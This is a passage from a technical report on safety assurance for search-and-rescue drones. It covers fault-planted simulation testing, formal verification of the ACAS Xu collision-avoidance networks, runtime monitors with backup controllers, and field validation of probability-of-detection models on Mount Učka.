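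The drone flies in a simulator built from laser scans of a replica mine in a laboratory. The coverage grid has 32 situations, defined by five features with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether something blocks the path, whether the drone must fly near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. The software repeatedly generates a situation at random, marks it in the grid, runs the mission and checks two rules. The drone must avoid collisions in all operating conditions, and it must slow down when it detects a person within a set distance.

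With the help of a depth camera, the drone followed its route for a while in total darkness and turned a corner before it hit a bar. This result is useful for a safety case because it gives the developers a clear choice. They can improve the drone, or exclude darkness from its operating domain and ensure that nobody flies it in the dark.

Proma and colleagues tested whether the method could detect faults by planting three, each derived from a HAZOP guideword, and the checks caught all of them. For LATE, they delayed the detection of a person by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. For UNINTENDED, they simulated a false collision every 20 seconds, and the drone hit a wall. For MORE, they increased the distance at which the drone treats a waypoint as reached, and it turned too soon and crashed.

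Planting faults is a good way to check a testing method, and safety teams could use it more. But three faults are very few. Even if they had been a random sample of plausible faults, which they were not, catching all three would show with 95% confidence only that the method catches more than about 37% of such faults. All three also had dramatic effects. Proma and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop in Stockholm in September 2025, describe it as an initial approach and claim success only for a small set of faults.

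A full coverage grid is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the software picks situations uniformly at random, it needs about 130 flights on average to visit all 32. But one successful flight in a situation provides almost no information about the failure rate there. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95%. Bounding the rate at 1% in every situation would take about 300 flights without a failure in each, or 9,600 in all. The grid also covers only a small selection of the thousands of combinations in the full description of the mine's operating domain. Developers can therefore use coverage to find situations they have not tested, but they still need repeated trials to learn how often the drone fails in the situations it has visited.

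For a search drone, the grid would need features such as tree cover, the colour of the casualty's clothing and whether she is lying down or waving. The tests would also need a rule about detecting casualties, because both rules in *SCALOFT* concern collisions and speed, and a drone that flew safely past a casualty and reported nobody would pass. Developers could plant a fault that suppresses the detector's output for a few seconds while a simulated person is in view. If the system then marks that ground as searched and no check raises an alarm, they have found a failure that their collision tests would not reveal.

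## Collision-avoidance networks: proofs before flight and monitors during it

Rescue helicopters and search drones often fly low over the same hillside, and a collision could kill everyone aboard the helicopter. Engineers can define this failure exactly, as two aircraft closer than a stated distance, so collision avoidance is the part of a search system where asking for a mathematical proof is most reasonable. Right-of-way rules determine which aircraft gives way, but a drone without a pilot still needs software to carry out the manoeuvre.

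The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs include the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, and the time until the two aircraft lose safe vertical separation. Once a second it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no action, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

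The designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

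This compression made the system harder to check. Engineers can inspect every entry in a finite table, but a network also gives answers for inputs between those entries, which its designers may never have examined. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out bad answers between the tested points.

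### A proof worked by hand

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any given set of "on" units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

A verifier starts with a range for each input, which together form a box, and a forbidden output. It searches the box for an input that produces that output. If it finds one, the input is a counterexample to the property that the forbidden output never occurs. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every point in the box.

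Take a toy network with one input and two units. The input x is the sideways position of an intruder in hundreds of metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The output y is a rate of turn in degrees per second:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For any intruder between 100 metres to the left and 200 metres to the right, the turn rate must not exceed 1.5 degrees per second. The input box is −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and the forbidden output is y > 1.5.

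The verifier first computes a rough bound on y. In this box, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single x produces both. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the state of each unit.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
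| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 2 − x | 1 |
| Off | On | None: x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1 | – | – |

The turn never exceeds 1 degree per second in any case, which proves the requirement for infinitely many positions with four short calculations.

Now suppose retraining changes the last line to y = 2h₁ − 3h₂. With only the first unit on, y is 2x, which reaches 2 when x is 1. The verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample. A tester who tried only −1, 0 and 2 would have seen turns of 0, 0 and 1 and passed the network.

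### From two units to 300

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that can each be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, avoids nearly all of these patterns by delaying the choice between on and off for each unit. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It treats a unit's input and output as separate numbers that may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has had to repair the same unit five times.

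It also tightens the limits on each unit as it goes. In the toy network, narrowing the box to 1.2 ≤ x ≤ 2 forces both units on, so neither needs to be split. In the real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others. This analysis works directly on the network's weights, whereas the model checking of the delivery vehicle's policy used a model estimated from 5,000 runs.

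They checked ten properties. One is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (about 460 to 550 metres), almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 290 metres per second or more. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks it applied to in just under eight hours.

Reluplex timed out entirely on one other property, and for four of 45 networks on another. It found an input for which one network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also suggested this error, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. One property failed in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. They may well be right, but when a team relaxes a requirement after failing it, the safety case should require a separate justification.

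The proofs also have a small gap because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. They rewrote 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, as a question about a network. No one knows whether any algorithm can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (the P versus NP problem). The result concerns only the worst case, and Katz and colleagues note that solvers of this type often perform reasonably well in practice.

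### Correct advisories and a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by a single network. A helicopter crew cares whether the two aircraft will miss each other if the drone follows its advisories for the next minute. That depends on how the drone moves after each advisory and which advisories the other networks then give. Engineers call the analysis of this whole sequence closed-loop analysis, because each output affects the next input.

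In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) made assumptions that favoured the early prototype networks: perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart.

Their program worked backwards from the collisions. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. For each small group of collision states, it calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and discarded positions where the networks would have issued a different advisory. It repeated this until no earlier positions remained, or until it reached positions more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not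 yet active. In the second case, it had found a complete encounter ending in a collision.

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe at all speeds in its operating range, but the program usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding.

In one encounter, a fast intruder comes up behind a drone flying at about 35 metres per second and already clear of the intruder's path. The system orders a weak right turn while the aircraft are still 16.6 kilometres apart. Fifty-four seconds later, after more right turns, they are 77 metres apart. None of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked covers any moment of this encounter, so proving all ten would not have prevented it.

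In another case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the angle that gives its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. Programmers make the same mistake in ordinary code, but there they can find the faulty line and correct it.

They also simulated random encounters, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each of two cases. With the aircraft at the same height, a batch had 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. By the rule of three, one batch without collisions supports a claim of fewer than two collisions per million encounters. That claim would be true for encounters chosen at random in this way, but it would understate the risk for a rescue service whose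 drones regularly met helicopters in one of the rare bad configurations.

A proof succeeded under narrower conditions. With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collision. At 964 feet per second, collisions were still possible. The proof applies only to a version of the system with the rounding built in, which a manufacturer would have to install in place of the original. Bak and Tran consider the rounding attractive for certification because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The network would closely resemble the table the designers started with, but use roughly a thousandth of the memory.

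The program also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Because the analysis includes every starting position, it catches many such encounters at a slightly different moment, but a complete proof would need the continuous-time extension that Bak and Tran outline.

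None of this transfers directly to a search drone. The networks' operating range begins at 100 feet per second (about 110 kilometres an hour), and 1,000 feet per second is nearly the speed of sound. The lesson for search drones is that a safety case for collision avoidance needs a claim about whole encounters that accounts for the drone's real speeds, turning ability and delays.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

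The problems that took Reluplex hours or days are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A minimal tool written for teaching solved almost half.

The range of problems has widened too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track of the 2025 competition. In 2026 there were 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all, and the winning tool solved nearly 94% of them. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second.

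Verifiers also give wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is harder to expose if no other tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore uses 3-SAT formulas with known answers, written as networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs that another program can check. Until they do, a safety case that relies on a claimed proof should include the same result from at least two independently written tools.

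The one object detector in the competition's main track shows how far these methods are from handling images from a search drone's camera. It is a version of YOLOv2, a well-known design, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one, and it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 12-megapixel photograph has more than 4,000 times as many pixels. If each pixel covered 2 centimetres of ground, the detector's image would show a square about a metre across, too small to contain an adult lying at full length.

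The property also covers only small changes to each test picture. The verifier has to show that, after any change to the pixels within a small bound, at least one box still marks the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof is useful evidence that slight noise will not make the detector lose a person it has found, but a proof about one photograph of a walker in a red jacket does not cover a walker in a grey one. Another set of problems, for an indoor robot, covers real movement of the camera, but by distances such as ten micrometres, which a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels in a millionth of a second.

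Specifying the input box is a harder obstacle than network size. The main track already includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its problems change only a single pixel. For ACAS Xu, "an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" is already a range of numbers. Faster verifiers will not remove the obstacle for search images, because a person lying under a pine tree has no such description in pixel values.

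### A simple controller behind the learned one

If engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can restrict what it can do in flight. The Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and lets the complex controller fly while there is still room to recover. At the limit of that margin, the monitor switches to the simple controller, which might only be able to brake and hover.

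Shielding applies the same idea to individual actions. The learned policy proposes a heading, and the shield blocks or replaces it if that heading could lead to a state where the drone can no longer avoid an accident. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) says the idea entered drone practice through ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this kind of runtime assurance. In all of these designs, the safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup and their sensors, so the learned policy need not be interpretable.

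The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. For a drone that must stop before a fixed obstacle, the trigger distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e + m

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking begins, a is the deceleration, e is the largest error in the measured distance, and m is the clearance that must remain. Suppose that the drone flies at 10 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and 12.5 metres while braking. With 1 metre for sensor error and 2 metres of clearance, the monitor must act at 18.5 metres. At 5 metres per second the figure is about 7.6 metres.

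Borghoff and colleagues also had to account for stopping distance in a simulation of drones and ground vehicles. At 5 metres per second, their drones stopped about 4 metres after crossing the trigger distance, so the default trigger distance of 1.5 metres would have been useless. They set the monitor to block movement below 10 metres and allow it again above 12. The gap keeps a drone near the limit from switching rapidly between blocked and allowed movement.

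The formula also gives the maximum safe speed for a given detection range. If the sensor can reliably detect a bare branch only within 12 metres, the drone in the example must fly no faster than about 7.4 metres per second, even if its search policy outputs a higher speed. If a strong tailwind halves the drone's deceleration, the trigger distance at 10 metres per second grows from 18.5 to 31 metres. A proof that the drone always stops in time therefore depends on the assumed deceleration, and the safety case has to state the wind and payload for which that figure holds.

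Stopping is a poor response to an approaching helicopter. The drone in the example takes 2.8 seconds to stop, and in that time a helicopter flying towards it at 30 metres per second covers another 84 metres. The trigger distance therefore rises to about 100 metres, and the drone still ends up hovering in the helicopter's path. The backup needs a different manoeuvre, such as descending to a height that the helicopter will not use, and its developers must verify that manoeuvre over hillsides and trees.

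The monitor's placement matters as much as its settings. In the first version by Borghoff and colleagues, the monitor issued a veto but relied on the program steering the drone to obey it. When they simulated a compromised steering program, it ignored the veto and the monitor prevented no collisions. They then placed a separate gate between that program and the autopilot to block any command the monitor had not approved. With the gate, the monitor prevented every collision that the compromised program or a forged mission would have caused. They argue for building the monitor from analogue circuits so that faulty or hostile software cannot interfere with it, but in these tests they simulated the circuits in software.

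### The limits of a monitor

A monitor can act only on the data from its sensors. If a laser scanner gets no reflection from a power line, the calculated distance to the nearest obstacle may be 40 metres when the true distance is 4, and even a perfectly verified monitor will let the drone fly on. The risk is greater if the monitor shares a sensor with the learned policy, because one fault can then give both of them wrong data.

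Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments for the UK's defence laboratory, in which a monitor is built from separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On a search drone, these might check that there is enough light, that the scanner is working, and that the commanded speed suits the distance ahead. A writer using the templates also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold. The power line is a defeater for the claim that the drone stops before obstacles, and the argument is incomplete until somebody addresses it with a test or a restriction on where the drone may fly.

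Tests on real equipment are the best way to find such gaps. Farrell and colleagues' collection of cases includes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with 20 written requirements. Its runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. But trials on a physical test bed also revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

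A monitor can also end a search unnecessarily. The standard settings in the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues treated a tilt of more than 30 degrees as unsafe, although the autopilot normally tilts a drone by up to 45 degrees when accelerating. They raised the limit to 60 degrees for the drones. Sensor errors can also cause false alarms. A scanner that takes ten readings a second and gives a false close reading once in 10,000 will trigger the monitor about every 17 minutes, perhaps once a flight. Requiring three close readings in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but the 0.2-second delay would add 2 metres to the trigger distance at 10 metres per second. It would also do little about errors that persist across readings, such as reflections from heavy rain.

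Developers should therefore report how often the monitor intervenes on ordinary search flights, and how much ground goes unsearched as a result.

No monitor can reliably catch the people a detector misses. Collision monitoring works because a simple instrument can measure distance independently of the learned policy. An equivalent monitor for detection would need an instrument that reliably shows where people are, and a team that had one would use it to search. A thermal camera can find some of the people an ordinary camera misses, but a rock or thick canopy may hide a person from both.

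A monitor can still measure blur, light, height and speed, and avoid marking ground as searched when they fall outside the range in which the detector performed well in trials. This prevents some false claims that an area is empty, but it doesn't help when the picture is sharp, the light is good and the detector fails to recognise a person in view.

### Proofs for hand-written code

Proof is easier to apply to conventional software because engineers can state what each part must do. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers wrote the requirements for the debris-grasping arm in a restricted form of natural language with a precise meaning. The researchers used runtime monitors along with Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that code meets its specification. Engineers can also apply proof to monitors, and Borghoff and colleagues cite ModelPlex as earlier work on verified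 runtime monitors.

A proof covers only the stated property. A proof that a drone's monitor program never crashes would not show that the trigger distance is long enough. Engineers would have to state that requirement separately, along with their assumptions about braking and sensor error.

Even so, the developers of a search drone can gain most from applying proof to its hand-written parts. The monitor, the gate in front of the autopilot and the battery logic are all short programs with requirements that fit on a page, so developers should offer more than test results for them. Where a simple rule will do, such as a minimum distance from trees or a fixed response to an approaching helicopter, it is also worth moving the function out of the learned policy and into ordinary code.

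The detector can't benefit in the same way, because it has no such requirement to prove. Testers still have to estimate its chance of finding a person in real vegetation and light by flying it over people whose positions they know.

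## The Mount Učka experiment: does the predicted chance of detection hold in the field?

In a trial on 27 October 2024, researchers at the University of Rijeka flew autonomous drones over 78 volunteers on Mount Učka in Croatia. They knew each volunteer's assigned zone but not their exact position, which limited what they could conclude.

In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of the probability of detection, which search planners need. This is the chance that a search finds a person who is in the area searched. The program that steered the drones computed this probability throughout each flight, so the team could compare it with the share of volunteers that the drone found.

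The comparison was possible for only one of the five flights, and even there it did not settle the main question. The more useful result was incidental: the detector missed far more people in October than in a July trial on the same mountain, where it had performed very well.

### How the map steers the drone

The program begins with a map m₀, which gives the probability that the person is at each point x and adds up to 1 over the whole area. While a point is in the camera's view, it collects coverage:

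c(x, t) = ∫₀ᵗ ψ dτ

Here ψ is the strength of detection at each moment. It is zero outside the picture, and inside the picture it depends only on the distance from the camera. As coverage grows, the probability that the person is at x and still undetected shrinks:

m(x, t) = m₀(x) e^(−c(x, t))

The probability of detection for the whole search is one minus what remains on the map:

η(t) = 1 − ∫ m(x, t) dx

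A uniform coverage of 1 gives a 63% probability of detection, and a coverage of 2.3 gives 90%. Reaching 99% takes a coverage of 4.6, which requires twice as much flying as reaching 90%.

The exponential comes from treating a search as many brief glimpses. If n glimpses each have a chance c/n of finding the person, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − c/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−c) as n grows. This holds only if each glimpse's chance of success is unaffected by earlier failures.

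Suppose there is a 60% chance that the missing person is in a wood and a 40% chance that they are in a meadow. The drone searches the meadow with a coverage of 2.3 but the wood with only 0.5. That leaves a 4% chance that the person is in the meadow but undetected, and a 36% chance that they are in the wood but undetected. The probability of detection is therefore about 60%, and nine tenths of the remaining probability is in the wood, so the drone should search there next.

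To turn the map into a heading, the Rijeka team used a method called HEDAC (heat equation-driven area coverage), which treats undetected probability as a source of heat. It solves

α Δu = βu − m

for a temperature u, with no heat crossing the edge of the search area. The symbol Δ stands for the Laplace operator, which measures how the temperature at a point differs from the temperature around it. The solution is a smoothed version of m, and the ratio of α to β sets how far the warmth spreads. The drone turns towards the direction in which u rises fastest, as sharply as its turning rate allows. Once it has photographed a patch of ground, m falls there, the patch cools, and warmer ground elsewhere draws the drone away.

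In *Probabilistic Modeling and Control for Multi-UAV Search Over Uneven Terrain*, Lanča, Jakac and Ivić (2025) explain why distributing a drone's search effort in proportion to probability over time can be better than always flying to the most probable spot. The drone also searches some unlikely ground, which helps when the probability map is wrong.

A second program plans 15 seconds ahead and sets the drone's speed and height. The drone flies as fast as it can while staying near a chosen height and above a set minimum, which is at least 35 metres above the terrain. In flight 1, the drone kept within its speed and acceleration limits for about 1,400 seconds. This is good evidence for verification, because the drone moved as its designers specified. Whether η was right is a question of validity, and the answer depends almost entirely on ψ.

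The team took ψ from the detector's recall, the share of people in the images that the detector marks. Recall is a probability per image, but the formula needs a rate per second. If a recall of 0.5 is used as that rate, four seconds in view give a coverage of 2 and an 86% chance of detection. But if the detector misses people because branches block the view for all four seconds, the true chance is still 50%.

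### Seventy-eight people on a treasure hunt

Dumenčić and colleagues wanted to spread volunteers evenly over the ground without assigning positions. They put out 150 numbered markers, 50 in each of three zones of 43, 47 and 61 hectares, and sent 25 to 27 volunteers into each zone to look for them. Each volunteer carried a leaflet with a map and a log for jacket colour, times and markers found.

The detector was YOLOv8, from a widely used family of networks that locate and classify objects in a single pass over the image. The team had trained it further on pictures from the July trial, which had 28 participants. They had also measured its recall on those pictures, and the steering program used these recall figures in October.

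| Flight | Drone and camera | Chosen height | Zones | Duration | Could the team compare predicted and observed detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matrice 210, X5S | 55 m | A, B, C | 23 min | Yes |
| 2 | Matrice 210, X5S | 75 m | A, B, C | 23 min | No: could not tell individuals apart |
| 3 | Matrice 210, Z30 | 75 m | A, B, C | 22 min | No: could not tell individuals apart |
| 4 | Mavic 2, built-in | 55 m | B, C | 15 min | No: could not tell individuals apart |
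| 5 | Matrice 210, X5S | 55 m | A | 25 min | No: too few people in the images |

To compare η with reality, the team had to know when the drone first found each volunteer, so they used clothing to tell people apart in the aerial images. However, several volunteers had not written down a colour, and others took off a jacket during the search. Unexpected fog blurred the later flights, and even a human annotator could hardly find anyone in the Z30 camera's images. The Z30 flight still yielded the most labelled people, which raises some doubt about the labels.

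The volunteers didn't stay evenly spread either. Some lost their phone signal, couldn't check their position and strayed out of their zones. Many climbed to the highest point to visit the two drone operators, and the largest cluster of images showing people comes from there.

The treasure hunt was also an easier test than a real search, because the volunteers were fit, upright and moving through low vegetation. None of them played a casualty lying still under a bush for shelter, as a walker with a broken ankle might. Their movement did not fit the search model well either, which assumes that the person stays still.

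### A correlation of 0.99

For flight 1, Dumenčić and colleagues plotted the predicted probability of detection alongside the share of people the detector had found so far. The two curves rise together, and the paper concludes that the results validate the search model. It graphs the comparison but does not state the two rates. The journal version, *Experimental Validation of UAV Search and Detection System in Real Wilderness Environment* (2025), adds a correlation of 0.99 between the curves.

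That figure is very weak evidence that the prediction was correct. Suppose the program predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at four moments, and the drone has found 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The correlation is exactly 1, although each prediction is twice the true value. The journal version also reports a rank correlation of 1, but any two steadily rising curves will produce that, and cumulative counts can only rise.

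The shape of both curves probably depends more on the route than on the detector. At 55 metres, the X5S camera photographs a strip at most 70 metres wide. Even at its top speed of 10 metres per second, with no overlap between strips, the drone could cover only about 98 of the 152 hectares in 1,400 seconds. Both curves climb as the drone reaches new ground, whether the detector finds nearly everyone there or only half. How well the detector works shows in the curves' height, so the team should have compared heights.

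Even a perfect count would have tested the prediction only roughly. If the program predicted 40% and the drone found 31 of 78 people, the 95% interval for the detection rate would still run from about 29% to 51%.

Lanča and colleagues also report that field detection rates closely matched their model's predictions, and that performance remained stable when conditions were far from ideal. Such a match is most convincing when it covers bad conditions as well as good ones, and Flight 1 was the easy case at Učka, with little fog and a low chosen height.

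### From July to October

The detector's recall depends strongly on ground resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Shoulders 45 centimetres wide span about 34 pixels at 1.3 centimetres per pixel, but only 14 at 3.25. Dumenčić and colleagues group their results by resolution rather than height, because different cameras at the same height resolve different amounts of detail.

| Ground per pixel | July trial | October, flights 1–3 | October, flight 4 | October, flight 5 |
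|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 cm | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2.5–3.0 cm | 0.90 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 3.0–3.5 cm | 0.88 | 0.37 | – | – |

In July, recall continued to fall at coarser resolutions, to 0.70 at 5.0–5.5 centimetres per pixel and 0.14 at 6.0–6.5. In October, it fell at much finer resolutions. At 1.5–2 centimetres per pixel, the detector missed about 4% of people in July and between 29% and 49% in October.

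The July figures came from the same small dataset that trained the detector, with people mostly grouped along one path. October brought fog, new cameras and more varied backgrounds. Flight 5 deserves little weight, since its images contained only seven labelled people. (A recall of 0.38 can't be a simple share of seven or fewer, so overlapping image tiles may have counted someone twice.)

Recall at the same resolution differed between flights on the same day, so resolution can't be the whole explanation. In the model, however, ψ depends only on distance, so the program would predict the same chance of detection in fog as in sunshine.

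Dumenčić and colleagues give formulas from which the effect of the lower recall on the prediction can be calculated, though they do not calculate it themselves. Suppose the program uses the July recall of 0.95 and reports an even coverage of 2.3, which gives a 90% probability of detection. If the true recall is 0.37, as on flight 4, the true coverage is about 0.9 and the probability of detection is 59%.

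Even 59% would be too high for woodland, because annotators can label only the people they can see. A person hidden by thick canopy in every picture never counts as a miss. If trees completely hide three people in ten, a detector with a recall of 0.95 finds at most 67% of the people in the area.

The journal version also gives confidence intervals for recall, which the team obtained by drawing 100 images at random 200 times. These intervals reflect only the variation between images from one foggy day on one mountain, so they cannot predict recall on another day.

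### What a wrong figure does to a search

A commander uses the probability of detection to decide what an empty result means. If the prior probability that the person is in the area is P, and the search has a probability of detection D, then after a failed search the probability is

P′ = P(1 − D) / (1 − PD)

If there is a 60% chance that the missing person is in a particular valley, a failed search with a claimed 90% chance of detection lowers that to 13%, and most commanders would move their teams elsewhere. If the true chance of detection is 50%, the probability that the person is in the valley is still 43%.

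In 100 such searches, the person is in the valley 60 times. If the searches find the person in 90% of those 60 cases, they miss 6, so the person is in the valley in 6 of the 46 searches that find nobody. If they find the person in 50%, they miss 30, so the person is in the valley in 30 of the 70 searches that find nobody.

The error also affects the rest of the map. If the other 40% of the probability was in the next valley, the claimed figure raises it to 87%, when it should be 57%. The next valley is still the better place to look, but the commander would search the first one far too little.

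### Three passes over the same trees

The obvious remedy for a weak detector is to fly over the area again. Three passes that each detect half the people give

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

if the passes are independent. Now suppose that half the hiding places can never be seen from the air, and the detector always finds people in the other half. One pass still finds 50%, but so do three, or thirty. With the same prior of 60%, a commander who assumed independence would put the chance that the person is still in the valley at 16%. The correct figure is still 43%.

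Most real ground probably lies between these extremes. If half the places give a 90% chance of detection per pass and the other half 10%, the average for one pass is again 50%, and three passes raise it to 63.5%. Whenever some places stay harder to see than others, repeated passes find fewer people than you would expect from the average. The exponential formula has the same weakness, because it adds up coverage as if each second spent over a pine tree were as useful as the one before.

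A trial can measure whether repeated passes miss the same people. The testers hide volunteers, fly several passes, and record which passes found each volunteer. If three passes that each find 50% of the volunteers together find 60%, instead of the 87.5% expected from independent passes, the misses repeat, and the planner should assume that a second identical pass adds much less to the chance of detection. A pass from another angle may reveal someone hidden behind a tree trunk. Under closed canopy, a ground team or a dog will usually add more than another flight.

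### People partly hidden from view

At Učka the team recorded resolution but not how much of each person the camera could see. Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) built the *NOMAD* dataset to measure how that visibility affects detection. They filmed 100 actors at 12 locations, including farms, a quarry and a lake shore, in summer and in snow. Each actor walked, lay down and hid behind an obstacle, then repeated the routine with the drone at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres. Each figure is both the drone's height and its horizontal distance from the actor, so at "10 metres" the camera is about 14 metres away and looks down at an angle.

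Annotators drew a box around the actor in 42,825 frames and scored how much of the body was visible. Each body part adds a fixed percentage to the score, or half that percentage if less than half of the part is visible. The total puts the frame into one of ten visibility levels.

Three standard detectors did reasonably well at 10 metres with the whole body in view. Their scores fell sharply with distance, and also with occlusion at the closest distance. None had been trained on aerial images, so a fair test needed retraining. In the follow-up paper *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) trained a detector on images of 80 of the actors, validated it on ten more and tested it on the last ten. They still describe its performance as "too poor" when less than half the body is visible at distances over 10 metres. The Rijeka drones flew at 55 metres or more most of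 the time.

Changing how the detector was trained helped slightly. Russell Bernal and colleagues had asked online workers to find the person in about 4,900 of the images, and found that people also do worse as distance and occlusion increase. The workers concentrated on where the person was and paid little attention to outlining them tightly. The researchers therefore trained the detector to get the centre of the box right first. This improved results mainly at 70 metres and required no extra computation in flight. At 90 metres, the difficulty of the task limited the new method too.

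These scores are not probabilities of detection, because they combine missed people with false alarms and penalise badly fitting boxes, which would not matter to a rescue team. A drone also films a person for several seconds, and one good frame may be enough. Russell Bernal and colleagues suggest that a drone could descend for a closer look after a doubtful sighting. This would help find someone half hidden by a bush, if the detector responds at least weakly.

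Every labelled frame in the dataset shows at least part of the actor, so the dataset provides no information about people who are completely hidden. Measuring the share of missing people who are invisible from the air requires trials that place volunteers where lost people end up.

### Simulations that assume a detection rate

Search simulations often assume the detector's performance and test the route. This is reasonable for comparing routes, but the resulting success rates depend on the assumed performance.

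Angelis and Boukas simulated a search for people who had fallen overboard, giving the detector a 30%, 50% or 100% chance of finding a person in each frame. The best search method found 80.4%, 81.9% and 82.6% of people respectively, so a detector that misses a person in 70% of frames seems almost as good as a perfect one.

Independence explains most of this. The simulated camera takes 30 frames a second. With a 30% chance in each frame, the probability of missing someone ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and ten frames take a third of a second. At a height of 60 metres the drone keeps a person in view for about two and a half seconds as it passes. (A spiral search did fall, from 85% to 77%, which suggests that the simulation made fewer separate attempts than 30 a second would imply.)

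At sea, whatever causes a miss often persists across frames. Glare can cover one side of the picture for a whole pass, and dark clothing can make a person hard to detect in every frame. If "30%" meant that the detector can recognise three people in ten and never the other seven, the best method would find about 25% of people instead of 80%. Angelis and Boukas acknowledge that detection varies with light and unfamiliar scenes, and they propose large field tests as a next step.

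Dantas and colleagues go further and assume that visiting the cell containing the person always leads to detection. Their planner also gives full credit for every repeat visit, so two visits to a cell with a 20% chance of containing the person score 0.4. If the actual chance of detection were 60% per visit, the first visit would add 0.12 to the probability of finding the person, and the second only about 0.05, even if detection on each visit were independent. They state that both assumptions should be removed before field trials.

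In their tests of faulty maps, a strongly biased map was worse than no map, but maps with moderate errors were still better than none. Moderate noise reduced the share of victims found from 52% to 48%, and moderate bias reduced it to 45%. An overstated probability of detection also acts as a bias. If detection is worst under trees, the error is largest where a walker may have gone for shelter.

### Testing on the searches that happen

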